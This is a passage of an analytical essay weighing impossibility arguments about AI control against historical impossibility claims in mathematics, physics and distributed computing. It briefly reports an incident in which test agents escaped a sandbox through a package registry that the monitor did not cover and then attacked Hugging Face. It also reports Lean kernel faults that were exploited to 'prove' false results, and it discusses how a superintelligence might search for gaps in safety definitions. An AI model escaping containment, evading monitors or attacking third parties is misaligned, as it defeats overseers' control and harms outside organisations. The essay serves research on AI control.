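4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outsiders using other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the kernel accepted all 175,187 modules and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

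Computers did most of this work, but people had to vet the statement of the hypothesis. It helped that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) contained a formal statement and was published more than a year before the proof appeared. Number theorists could examine that statement without understanding any of the 17 million lines.

The checkers themselves can contain bugs. In July 2026, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) described one that could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. This could happen only if a malicious program was running alongside the kernel. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a different fault in the kernel, which Lean's developers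 fixed an hour after it was reported. In September, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced repairs to three faults that people had found by attacking the kernel with AI. Using several independent checkers is a good defence, since a false proof would have to pass them all. For a theorem that has passed such checks, the chance of a mistake in the derivation is tiny.

Much more doubt remains about what the theorem means. Kang and Kim list four things that a machine-checked proof of safety takes for granted:

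- The checker accepts only genuine proofs.
- The axioms do not contradict one another.
- The definitions express what people mean by safety.
- The mathematical model matches the system that people actually use.

A proof that safety is impossible rests on the same four assumptions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need only a version of the first three, because it concerns numbers rather than a system that has to be deployed.

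An incident in July 2026 showed how the model used in a proof can fail to match the real system. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment with its usual safeguards switched off, and they escaped through a registry of software packages, the only part of the environment connected to the internet. Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim note that the escape route did not pass through the environment's monitor. A proof that nothing could get past the monitor might have been correct and still useless. An impossibility proof can fail in the opposite way, by describing a machine with more freedom than the one people build.

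Lean will accept a correct proof about a badly chosen definition, so people still have to check the definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) introduces a tool that picks out the definitions that can affect a theorem's meaning, so that people know which ones to read. This helps a great deal when they agree about what the words should mean, as mathematicians have long agreed about "prime number". Researchers still disagree about "harm" and "control".

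### AI theorems in Lean

Mathlib contains machine-checked proofs of the halting theorem and Rice's theorem. Nobody appears to have published a machine-checked proof that people cannot control an AI, although some related work exists.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) uses the proof checker Lean to check a classic theorem about expected utility. The theorem says that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency rules will choose as if maximising the average value of some score. The paper offers this as a foundation for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One condition in its code is labelled "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". Lean can check what follows from the formula under that label, but not whether a real AI that satisfied the formula would avoid catastrophes.

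*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) presents a mathematical model of human oversight of AI. Lean has checked seventeen of its theorems, which concern the order in which quantities rise and fall, without using any axioms. Some of the model's inequalities remain unchecked, and the paper does not conclude that control is impossible.

The closest thing to a formalised impossibility result is the planned Lean check of the core theorems in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which the paper described in June 2025 as "currently in progress". Another way to defend near-certainty is to admit that each argument might be wrong but point out how many there are. The paper's theorems are a good test of this defence.

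### Five pillars

Several arguments can support a conclusion more reliably than one. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Several physical theories implied that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not evaporate, it would be dangerous only if it could quickly shed its electric charge, which seemed unlikely. If it did shed its charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument still holds if the previous one fails, as the argument from old stars does if the theory of evaporation is wrong.

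Agreement among arguments is much weaker evidence when the same mistake can affect all of them. For more than thirty years, biologists thought that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46, because repeating the counts did not remove a systematic error.

Yao presents five "pillars of impossibility": safe systems are too rare to find, checking one would take too long, nobody can gather enough examples of rare disasters to train one, the rules of safety contain more information than a network can store, and training an AI to be more capable makes it less safe. Yao calls these five independent proofs, each sufficient by itself, but a few pages later says they are "not independent arguments" but confirmations of a single paradox. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for complicated behaviour. Yet to teach a machine to be safe, Yao argues, they would need examples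 covering every rule, which they could produce only if they already had the complete list.

The paradox leaves out the fact that people can often recognise a good example without knowing the rule behind it. A teacher can mark a translation as clumsy without being able to list everything that makes one clumsy. Choosing examples this way involves no contradiction, though it may leave dangerous gaps, which would be a practical problem.

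The pillar about rarity has a more specific fault. Yao claims that safe networks have "measure zero", which means that a network chosen at random has no chance of being safe. In the proof sketch, Yao observes that the border between safe and unsafe networks is infinitely thin, and says that a small change can always push a safe network across it. But a small change can do this only to a network that is already very near the border. If a heater is safe at any setting from 15 to 25 degrees, the border consists of just two points, and a heater set to 20 can tolerate a small change. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simpler kind (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas random sampling should have found none if safe policies had measure zero.

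This fault also affects the pillars about learning from data and about training, because each includes a theorem that assumes the set of safe systems is this thin. The pillar about checking does not need that assumption, but it requires a system to be safe on every possible input. Yao defends this strict standard by arguing that a hostile AI would search for the rare exceptions. Without a reason to expect hostility, though, a few unsafe inputs might never matter.

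### Two barriers and a proof of independence

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, claims only two barriers but offers a formal proof that they are independent. The computational barrier is that no fast procedure can correctly sort every AI into aligned and misaligned. For ordinary neural networks, this assumes a standard conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly. The statistical barrier is that a fast procedure can test only a limited number of inputs, and an aligned system might give the same answers as a misaligned one on all of them. Agarwal concludes that no check can be fast, approve every aligned system and never approve a misaligned one, although a check can have any two of these properties.

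To prove that the two barriers are independent, Agarwal imagines removing each in turn and finds that the other remains. Even if this is right, learning that one argument had failed could still make the other more likely to fail, in which case their support cannot simply be added together. Agarwal remarks that both theorems presuppose a definition of alignment that covers all possible inputs. Anyone who doubts that definition therefore has reason to doubt that either theorem is relevant, although a later passage says that the computational barrier would survive without this assumption. Agarwal also agrees that a fast check that never approves a misaligned system is achievable if people accept a guarantee for a limited range of inputs.

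The statistical barrier also depends on the checker being able to observe only what a system does, although Agarwal's definitions give the checker the system itself. Agarwal illustrates the barrier with a system that answers 1 to any number above a threshold and 0 to any other number, and that counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to numbers between the two thresholds, so no amount of testing outside that gap would tell them apart. But someone who could read the program could look up the threshold. In Agarwal's own experiment, a method that reads a small network's internal numbers certified 49% of the region in which the network was supposed to be safe, a region that contains infinitely many inputs.

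Two papers are too few to give an error rate. But both add their own steps to well-established results, and the faults are in those steps, not in the theorems by Turing and Rice. An impossibility argument therefore deserves much less confidence than the theorems it cites.

### One theorem counted many times

Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than 40 results and sort them into five groups by what makes the task impossible: limits on deduction, limits on learning from experience, things that look identical to an observer, goals that conflict, and computations that would take too long. Their collection is more varied than either of the other two, but nearly all the results they consider most damaging for AI safety come from the deduction group.

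Most results in that group share a method of proof. Given any procedure meant to answer a question about every program, the mathematician constructs a program that does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the impossibility of containing a superintelligence and of verifying software as consequences of Rice's theorem, and a result about checking robots' ethics as an extension of it. These three results are therefore not independent arguments.

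More recent work continues the pattern. Pérez-Acle explicitly derives every impossibility in his paper from the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita describes his results about fixed and self-modifying systems as two forms of the same obstruction. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent that combines a language model with a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, prediction is possible in principle but still infeasible in general.

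The proof method these arguments share is among the most thoroughly checked in mathematics, and a result does not become doubtful because another result uses the same proof. The problem is that the arguments also share the assumptions that connect them to real AI: that a correct answer is required in every case, and that the AI could be almost any program.

Some of the survey's other entries don't depend on this method but have a similar limitation. For example, Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that "sufficiently good regulators need not be optimal". They also observe that Yampolskiy's "Disobey!" proof would apply even to controlling oneself, which most people manage well enough.

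Anyone who collects impossibility results will end up with a long list of them, whatever the truth about AI. Ord and colleagues warn of expectation bias, the tendency to build a model that gives the answer one wanted, and think it can affect protesters who expect danger as well as advocates who expect safety. A fair tally would include proofs that people can verify or interrupt certain systems.

### How much a shared assumption costs

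Suppose five impossibility arguments each have a 30% chance of failing, and any one of them would be enough to establish X. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose that the five arguments share an assumption that has a 25% chance of being wrong, and that they all fail if it is. When the assumption is right, each argument has a one in fifteen chance of failing for some reason of its own. Each one still has a 30% chance of failing overall, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.3. But the chance that all five fail is now:

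0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)⁵ ≈ 0.25

This is about a hundred times higher than before. With a residual probability of 0.2, the cap on credence in X changes as follows:

| Number of arguments | All fail, if independent | Cap, if independent | All fail, with a shared assumption | Cap, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% | 30% | 76% |
| 2 | 9% | 92.8% | 25.3% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 99.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% |
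| 10 | 0.0006% | 99.9995% | 25.0% | 80.0% |

If the arguments share an assumption, the four extra ones raise the cap on credence only from 76% to 80%, and adding more cannot raise it above 80%. These figures use an illustrative 25% chance that the shared assumption is wrong. Someone nearly certain of the assumption could get much closer to the figures for independent arguments. However, a credence of 99.9% would still require the chance that the assumption is wrong to be no more than about one in 800, however many arguments depended on it.

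The table also depends on the assumption that a single sound argument would establish X. Since the theorems in the survey, and Agarwal's two, are about guarantees, this is true only if people will lose control of any system whose safety they cannot guarantee. The arguments all share that second assumption, and it is the one that most needs support. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves accept that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable" and ask how much would be enough.

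Several convincing arguments of different kinds would make a better case than five versions of Rice's theorem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws on theorems about verification, audits that found gaps in the monitoring of deployed AI systems, and the problem that developers train AI on imperfect substitutes for what they want. If the paper were wrong about undecidability, those gaps would still exist. Similarly, Landry's argument about self-sufficient machinery could hold even if every argument based on the halting problem failed. But gaps in monitoring can be repaired, and the 2026 paper claims only that reliable alignment in open-ended conditions is "generally infeasible". It allows that narrower alignment problems may be solvable.

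## What happened to earlier claims of impossibility

People have called many things impossible, and we know how some of those claims turned out. This record is more direct evidence about impossibility arguments than error rates in spreadsheets and medical papers. Optimists about AI often cite aeroplanes, while pessimists cite perpetual motion machines.

Earlier claims of impossibility fall into three groups. In the first, experts thought something was impossible but had no proof, and then somebody did it. In the second, a theorem remained true, but people reached the practical goal by dropping one of its assumptions. In the third, the goal stayed impossible in practice too.

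### Experts without a proof

In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb explained in a magazine why he thought a practical flying machine was out of reach. If a machine doubles in length, width and height, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. A machine big enough to carry a person therefore seemed far harder to get off the ground than one the size of a bird.

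Newcomb's geometry was correct, but it ruled out only some designs. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice the size has to fly only about 41% faster to carry twice the weight per unit of wing area. The Wrights had a petrol engine light enough to reach the necessary speed, and they did not build a scaled-up bird.

Yudkowsky warns that an impossibility claim covers every possible approach, and he illustrates this with heavier-than-air flight, nuclear energy and travel to the Moon. "It only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier," he writes in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. The claim that nobody can build a friendly AI covers every possible mind, including human minds, some of which are kind and wish they were kinder.

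This argument is strong against people in Newcomb's position, who have examined some methods and found them inadequate, but much weaker against a proof. Yudkowsky did not mean it as reassurance. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would get around to solving it in time.

Mathematicians have made similar mistakes about multiplication. The method that children learn takes about n² small multiplications for two n-digit numbers. In 1960, the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do substantially better, partly because nobody had found one in thousands of years. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, refuted him within about a week. Scientific American illustrates the trick with 12 × 34. The school method needs four products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba needed only three:

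- 1 × 3 = 3, which gives the hundreds.
- 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the units.
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two products leaves 10, which gives the tens.

The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408. With long numbers, one can split each number in half and repeat the trick on the halves, which multiplies the reduction in work.

Experts then settled on a new limit of about n log n steps. In 1971, Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that this many would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven eventually found a method that achieved it, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Fast methods cut each number into blocks and mix the blocks together in about log n rounds. Since every round involves all the blocks, n log n looked like a natural minimum. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, also describe it as "pretty enough to be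 optimal", but nobody had proved that it was.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a faster method for multiplying integers that one of its models had found. It takes about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number. Two weeks later, David Harvey, who had helped to reach the earlier bound of n log n, responded in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous", because nearly everyone had believed n log n was optimal, and then explains why he finds it plausible. Others have since checked the method in Lean and improved it.

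The result has no practical effect. OpenAI's first version had an ε of 2^−182, and the improved version has 2^−14.38, or about 0.00005. For numbers a billion bits long, the formula then gives a saving of about 0.016%, and the method's overheads would be many times larger. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explains in *What AI math is like* (2026) that computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they are faster only for inputs too large to occur, and he describes most of the recent AI discoveries this way. The experts were wrong in principle, but their claim still holds for any multiplication that anyone will perform, so an impossibility claim can fail without anything becoming possible in practice.

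Other beliefs about the limits of computation were disproved in the same month. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used an idea from an Anthropic model to refute two conjectures that were each about 50 years old. One held that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes essentially n² steps, but the new method takes about n^1.9992. Later in October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for solving a certain kind of logic puzzle must be.

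Besides wrongly calling things impossible, experts sometimes expect to find methods that cannot exist. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with n rows, takes about n³ steps by the obvious method. Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.807 in 1969, and others reduced it further. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues often expressed extreme confidence that the lowest possible exponent was 2. Tables could then be multiplied almost as fast as one can write down their entries, as Maier (2026) puts it in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4, so no method can be as fast as those colleagues expected.

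Trying to prove that something is impossible is a good way to find one's mistakes. Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, and her colleagues studied how n computer processes could take turns fairly when they communicated only through a single shared variable. They thought the variable would need at least n possible values, so that each process could record its presence. Their attempts to prove this kept failing, but the reasons for the failures showed what a working method would have to look like, and they then found one that used only about n/2 values (Lynch 1989, *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*). This supports Ellen's proposal to fund research into whether AI control is impossible, even for people who expect to find that it isn't.

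### Von Neumann's proof

Proofs have a better record than hunches, but people have often misread them. The best-known example comes from quantum mechanics, which generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that particles had further properties, called hidden variables, that determined each result in advance. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published what he and most physicists took to be a proof that no such theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

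A particle's spin shows how the proof works. In suitable units, measuring the spin along either of two perpendicular directions always gives +1 or −1. Measuring the quantity that represents their sum in quantum mechanics gives +1.41 or −1.41. Suppose that hidden variables fix all three results in advance. Von Neumann assumed that the third result must then equal the first two added together. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so the hidden variables cannot exist.

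The assumption looked harmless because it holds for averages over many particles, but there is no reason to accept it for a single particle. Nobody can measure the two spins at the same time, and measuring their "sum" takes a third arrangement of the apparatus, so its result need not equal the total of two results that nobody obtained. The philosopher Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed "a statement equivalent to the thesis to be proven", but hardly anybody noticed. David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952, yet in 1963 two physicists still described von Neumann's proof as a rather decisive answer. John Bell made the objection famous in 1966 and later called the proof "foolish".

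Bohm's theory has a drawback, which is that what one particle does can depend instantly on where another is, however far away. Bell proved that any hidden-variable theory that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics must have some feature of this kind, unless it gives up another assumption that most physicists want to keep. According to *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), Bell began his paper by explaining why the earlier impossibility proofs fell far short of their supposed conclusion.

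The philosophers Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks have defended von Neumann against Bell. Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misunderstood the claim, and that the proof establishes something important about hidden variables. On this reading, von Neumann showed that nobody can add hidden variables while keeping the way quantum mechanics represents measurable quantities, and Bohm's theory does not keep it. If Bub and Dieks are right, the theorem was sound, and the mistake was to treat it as a proof about every possible hidden-variable theory.

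### What a no-go theorem establishes

Physicists call results like von Neumann's no-go theorems. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, uses this history to ask what such a theorem can establish, and breaks it down into five parts:

- a goal, such as a theory with hidden variables
- physical assumptions, such as the conservation of energy
- the mathematics that represents those assumptions
- a framework, such as a particular theory or a simplified model
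- background beliefs about physics that nobody wants to give up

The theorem shows that these parts contradict one another, so physicists must give up at least one, but the proof does not determine which. They have usually given up the goal, because nobody had yet achieved it while the other parts looked like established science. Dardashti argues that this has often led them to draw the wrong lesson.

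His main example involves two kinds of symmetry. The laws of physics are the same in London as in Paris, which is a symmetry of space. The strong nuclear force acts the same way on protons and neutrons, which physicists call an internal symmetry. In the 1960s, many physicists hoped to merge the two kinds into a single larger symmetry. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that, under five stated conditions, the two could coexist but not mix. Most work on the problem then stopped.

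Within a few years of the Coleman–Mandula theorem, three groups had combined spacetime and internal symmetries in a way it seemed to rule out. The theorem relied on a sixth, unstated assumption, that a particular kind of algebra describes all symmetries. The three groups used a more general kind, which mathematicians had introduced in the 1950s. None of them had set out to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. The resulting theory, supersymmetry, predicts a partner for every known type of particle, but experiments have found none of these partners.

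Both cases are warnings about unstated or innocent-looking assumptions. Dardashti also argues, more importantly for AI, that an impossible goal may include an easier one that is possible. For example, a proof that nobody can build a perfectly reliable containment system does not show that nobody can build a fairly reliable one. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues similarly that some striking theorems about quantum physics have "no force" once the question is what systems people can build.

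No-go theorems are still useful. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) treats them as setting the limits of the framework in which they were proved. Knowing those limits saves people from wasting years on methods that stay within the framework.

### Levitation, microscopes and computers that must agree

In 1842, Samuel Earnshaw proved that fixed magnets cannot hold another magnet stably in mid-air. If they push it back when it strays up or down, they must push it further away when it strays sideways. The theorem assumes that the magnets have a constant strength. This assumption doesn't hold for materials such as graphite and water, which become magnetic only in a magnetic field, and then only weakly and in opposition to it. They therefore drift towards wherever the field is weakest. That point can be in mid-air, so a piece of graphite can float there.

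Diamagnetic repulsion is so weak that a small magnet can lift only a thin flake. In 1997, physicists in the Netherlands floated a live frog, which is mostly water, but they needed a field about 300,000 times as strong as the Earth's. Some magnetic trains instead avoid Earnshaw's theorem by using sensors to measure the gap between train and track, and a computer to continually adjust the current in the electromagnets. This can hold up a heavy train, but only while the sensors, computer and power supply all work.

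Microscopes seemed to have a firm limit as well. The German physicist Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that light of wavelength λ cannot separate two details closer together than about

d = λ / (2 NA)

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light and a very good lens, this is about 200 nanometres, which is larger than many viruses. In 1994, Stefan Hell proposed a way to see finer detail in specimens containing fluorescent dye, called STED microscopy. One beam makes a small spot of dye glow. A second beam, shaped like a doughnut, switches off the glow everywhere except in the middle. Neither beam is any sharper than Abbe's limit allows, but the light now comes from a much smaller area, and the microscope builds up a picture by scanning that area across the specimen. The assumption Hell dropped was that everything in the illuminated spot shines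 at once. The limit becomes

d = λ / (2 NA × √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the brightness of the second beam and Iₛ depends on the dye. Seeing details ten times finer requires a second beam 99 times as bright as Iₛ. Such a beam can bleach the dye and harm living cells, and the method shows only the parts of a specimen that hold dye.

The case most like AI control comes from computer science. Several computers often have to agree on something, such as whether a bank transfer went through, even if one of them breaks down. *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that when messages can take any length of time to arrive, every method of reaching agreement might run for ever, even if at most one computer fails. The other computers cannot tell whether a silent computer has crashed or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait for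 ever, and if they go ahead without it, it may resume and decide differently. *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (The Paper Trail, 2008) explains that researchers already knew how to reach agreement when messages arrive on time, and that the theorem ended years of dispute about what happens when they do not.

Engineers get round this theorem every day. One way is Michael Ben-Or's method, in which computers that cannot agree toss coins and try again. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls this "Beating Impossibility with Probability One" in the title of *Distributed Consensus* (2014). In a simplified case where each round has an even chance of ending in agreement, the chance that the computers are still undecided after 30 rounds is about one in a billion. An endless run remains possible, as the theorem states, but its probability is zero. However, nobody can give a time by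 which the computers will certainly have finished, and with many computers the average wait can be very long.

Another method, Paxos, never lets two computers reach different decisions, but it may stall. Its inventor, Leslie Lamport, described it as the rules of an imaginary parliament. In the version in the University of Washington's *Paxos*, the parliament is sure to pass a decree only if a majority of legislators is in the chamber and nobody enters or leaves for long enough. Real networks are usually stable enough to meet this condition, and many large online services depend on Paxos or a similar method.

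In a passage that aphyr quotes in *impossibility proofs*, Lynch, who proved the consensus theorem with two others, observes that developers who learn that their aim is impossible tend to keep trying, because their goals are flexible. If they cannot have something with certainty, they may settle for "sufficiently high probability". She thought the theorem might then lead them to state more clearly what their systems achieve.

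### Perpetual motion and the trisected angle

In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three old geometry problems, including dividing an angle into three equal parts. The academicians had no proof that the angle problem was insoluble, and physicists would not formulate the laws of thermodynamics until the middle of the next century. Like Newcomb, the academicians relied on judgement, and they were right about both the machines and the angle problem.

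A typical perpetual motion machine was a wheel with hinged weights, which swung outwards on the side going down and so had more leverage there. Inventors expected the wheel to turn for ever. But there are always more weights on the side going up, and over a full turn the two effects cancel, so friction brings the wheel to a halt. We can know that a new design will fail without examining it, because energy is conserved and a machine that does useful work has to get its energy from somewhere. Lipton (2013), in *no go theorems*, gives such machines as the standard example of what physicists mean by a no-go result.

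For the angle, the rules allow only a compass and a straightedge without markings. Pierre Wantzel showed in 1837 why this is not enough. These tools can construct only lengths that one can calculate from a starting length by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Dividing an angle of 60° into three requires a length x, the cosine of 20°, which satisfies

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

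No combination of those operations solves this equation, so the construction is impossible. It is possible for some other angles, such as 90°, so Wantzel's result is a worst-case one, like the halting theorem.

Amateurs have kept sending mathematicians ways to trisect an angle, and every one has contained a mistake or broken the rules. Archimedes knew that any angle can be trisected if one breaks the rules by putting two marks on the ruler. One can also get extremely close within the rules, because a compass and straightedge can halve an angle as often as one likes, and ¼ + ¹⁄₁₆ + ¹⁄₆₄ and so on adds up to ⅓. Stopping after ten terms leaves an error of about a third of a millionth of the original angle. The result therefore matters only to people who care about the rules for their own sake, and a carpenter who wants a third of an angle can easily get one.

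Perpetual motion is different because every machine has to conserve energy. The theorems that engineers sidestepped assumed a particular kind of magnet, microscope or network, so engineers could use another kind.

Ellen thinks long-term safe AI may be impossible, like perpetual motion. He concedes that history could support either conclusion, since flying machines and rockets to the Moon also once seemed impossible. But he asks how researchers who try one safety idea after another differ from the medieval inventors who kept building new perpetual motion wheels. Those inventors could have gone on forever without learning that the project was hopeless. He thinks researchers should define control, general AI and safety precisely, list the physical laws that any such system must obey, and see whether these lead to a contradiction.

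Ellen's question is a good one, and more failed attempts would not answer it. But nobody has found the law that the comparison needs, and his own account suggests that finding one is a long way off. He writes that what matters is whether the possible amount of control exceeds the necessary amount. Physicists can measure the energy that goes into a machine and the energy that comes out, but nobody has a way to measure either of Ellen's amounts, so nobody can yet show that one must be smaller than the other.

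### How much the record is worth as evidence

The cases above cannot show how often impossibility claims fail, because they were included for being famous. People enjoy stories about experts who were wrong, so Newcomb's article is still well known, while hardly anybody remembers the Academy's announcement. The countless engineers who correctly told a colleague that something would not work have left no record.

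Nobody has counted the whole class either. Lynch planned to spend a couple of weeks reading all the impossibility proofs in her branch of computer science, but gave up on a complete survey when she discovered how many there were. By 1989 she had found over 100 without searching very systematically. She also noticed that they all depended on the same fact, that each computer knows only what it can see for itself. Anyone who wanted to calculate a failure rate would therefore have to decide whether to count these proofs as one case or a hundred.

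Even a complete list would be biased, because a count made on any given day would include most of the failures and miss many of the successes. An unproved claim of impossibility that is false can be refuted at any time by somebody doing the thing. A true one can't be counted as a success until somebody proves it, which may take centuries or never happen.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 is a slightly fairer sample, because the company tried its model on a list of problems before anybody knew the answers. Aaronson reports that it attempted about 4,000 problems and published 372 results. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate answers to many problems are hard to compute. The proof vindicated a claim of impossibility that many researchers had doubted. According to Harvey, people had expected most of the results to be true, and the multiplication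 method stood out because they had not expected it. Still, the release covers only the problems that the model solved, and it concerns mathematics rather than engineering.

The record is more useful for showing where claims go wrong. The errors occurred in the step from the theorem to the practical conclusion. None of the sidestepped theorems turned out to be false. Earnshaw's theorem, Abbe's limit and the consensus theorem remain in the textbooks, and even von Neumann's critics mostly attacked an assumption rather than his algebra. In Ord's terms, the weak point was the model, as it is for the AI arguments.

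It does not follow that every impossibility claim has a way around it. We can group old cases only because we know how they ended. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, distinguishes several reasons why progress in physics might really be impossible, and argues that people at the frontier cannot tell which, if any, applies. An engineer in 1850 could not have known from history alone whether heavier-than-air flight was more like levitation or perpetual motion.

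A more serious objection to taking comfort from the workarounds is that most of them tolerate occasional failure. A biologist who bleaches a specimen can prepare another, and a network that stalls can try again a second later. With a superintelligence, Yampolskiy warns, people may get only one attempt. If a single failure could be final, "sufficiently high probability" must mean a far stricter standard than it does for a bank transfer, and people would have to know they had met it without ever seeing the system fail.

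The objection is weaker against some workarounds than others. The designers of Paxos could not avoid failure altogether, so they chose which kind to have. Their computers may stop making decisions but will never make contradictory ones. Similarly, a gatekeeper that runs only programs with a proof of safety will refuse some safe programs in order to avoid running unsafe ones. Such a system does not need a second chance, provided that people have defined safety correctly and can tolerate the refusals. Both conditions are demanding, because a company losing money over the refusals will be tempted to relax the rules, and a superintelligence, unlike levitating graphite, might search for gaps in the definition.

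### Where the AI arguments belong

The arguments for near-certainty differ so much that they do not all belong in the same group. The table gives the closest historical case for each:

| Argument about AI | Closest case | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's observation that nobody has a control mechanism that would work on a superintelligence | Flight before 1903, or trisecting an angle before 1837 | Expert judgement without a proof, which may be right or wrong |
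| Alfonseca and colleagues' proof from the halting problem, and others like it | The consensus theorem | The theorem is true, but people may not need an answer in every case |
| Yampolskiy's order "Disobey!" | Trisecting an angle | The proof holds under strict rules that matter little in practice |
| Arvan's argument that tests cannot rule out hidden misbehaviour | Abbe's limit before 1994 | One way of looking has a limit, and nobody has yet found a good enough alternative |
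| Rudnick's argument from the definition of superintelligence | Von Neumann's proof, as Hermann saw it | A premise comes very close to assuming the conclusion |
| Landry's argument about self-sufficient machinery | Perpetual motion, if the argument succeeds | It would apply to every design, but it still lacks an established law |

The halting arguments have the most rigorous mathematics but also the clearest workaround, since most real programs plainly halt, as Lipton (2009) points out in *are impossibility proofs possible*. Biology also avoids the hard cases. Predicting how an arbitrary protein will fold may be extremely hard, but Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* observes that living things use proteins that fold reliably. Building AI systems to be checkable applies the same idea. How burdensome this would be is unknown. Past workarounds range from trivial, as with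 the marked ruler, to impractical for everyday use, as with the floating frog. If a checkable superintelligence turned out to be too slow or too limited to compete with an unchecked one, nobody would use the workaround.

No one has yet found such a workaround for the limit on testing that Arvan argues for. Hell got past Abbe's diffraction limit by interfering with the specimen instead of just looking at it, and researchers who study or alter a model's internal workings are trying to get past Arvan's limit in a comparable way.

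Landry's argument is the only one in the table that could put AI control in the same group as perpetual motion, because it is meant to hold whatever the machines' designers do. To do that, it would need a principle about selection and side effects that physicists or biologists could test as thoroughly as they have tested the conservation of energy. For now, it has the same standing as the Academy's 1775 decision and Newcomb's 1903 article.

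## Whether "indefinitely" means certain failure or a yearly risk

On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy said a "perpetual safety machine" must "never, ever have a single slip up", however advanced AI becomes and whoever tries to misuse or hack it. He does not deny that people could stay in control for some time, and told the Lex Fridman Podcast that they might do a good job with the next few models, but that at some point "the cognitive gap is too big". In his 2022 paper, he also allows that some types of control may be possible in certain situations.

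His comparison with perpetual motion is therefore about control that never ends. Something that cannot last for ever may still last a very long time. A battery-powered bell at Oxford University has rung almost without a break since 1840. Physics guarantees that it will stop one day, but that did not mean it would stop by 1940.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, breaks the argument Yampolskiy made to Fridman into separate premises. Several concern guarantees. One is that formal verification can approach but never reach 100% certainty. Another is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code elsewhere in its environment, so no guarantee about its properties would last. The study also identifies an unstated premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. The conclusion is that control is "effectively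 unsolvable in the long run", meaning that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. But a system without such a guarantee might fail next week, in a million years or never.

A forecast for this century needs an estimate of how the risk is spread over time. Statisticians describe this with the hazard rate, the chance that a failure happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

### The same risk every year

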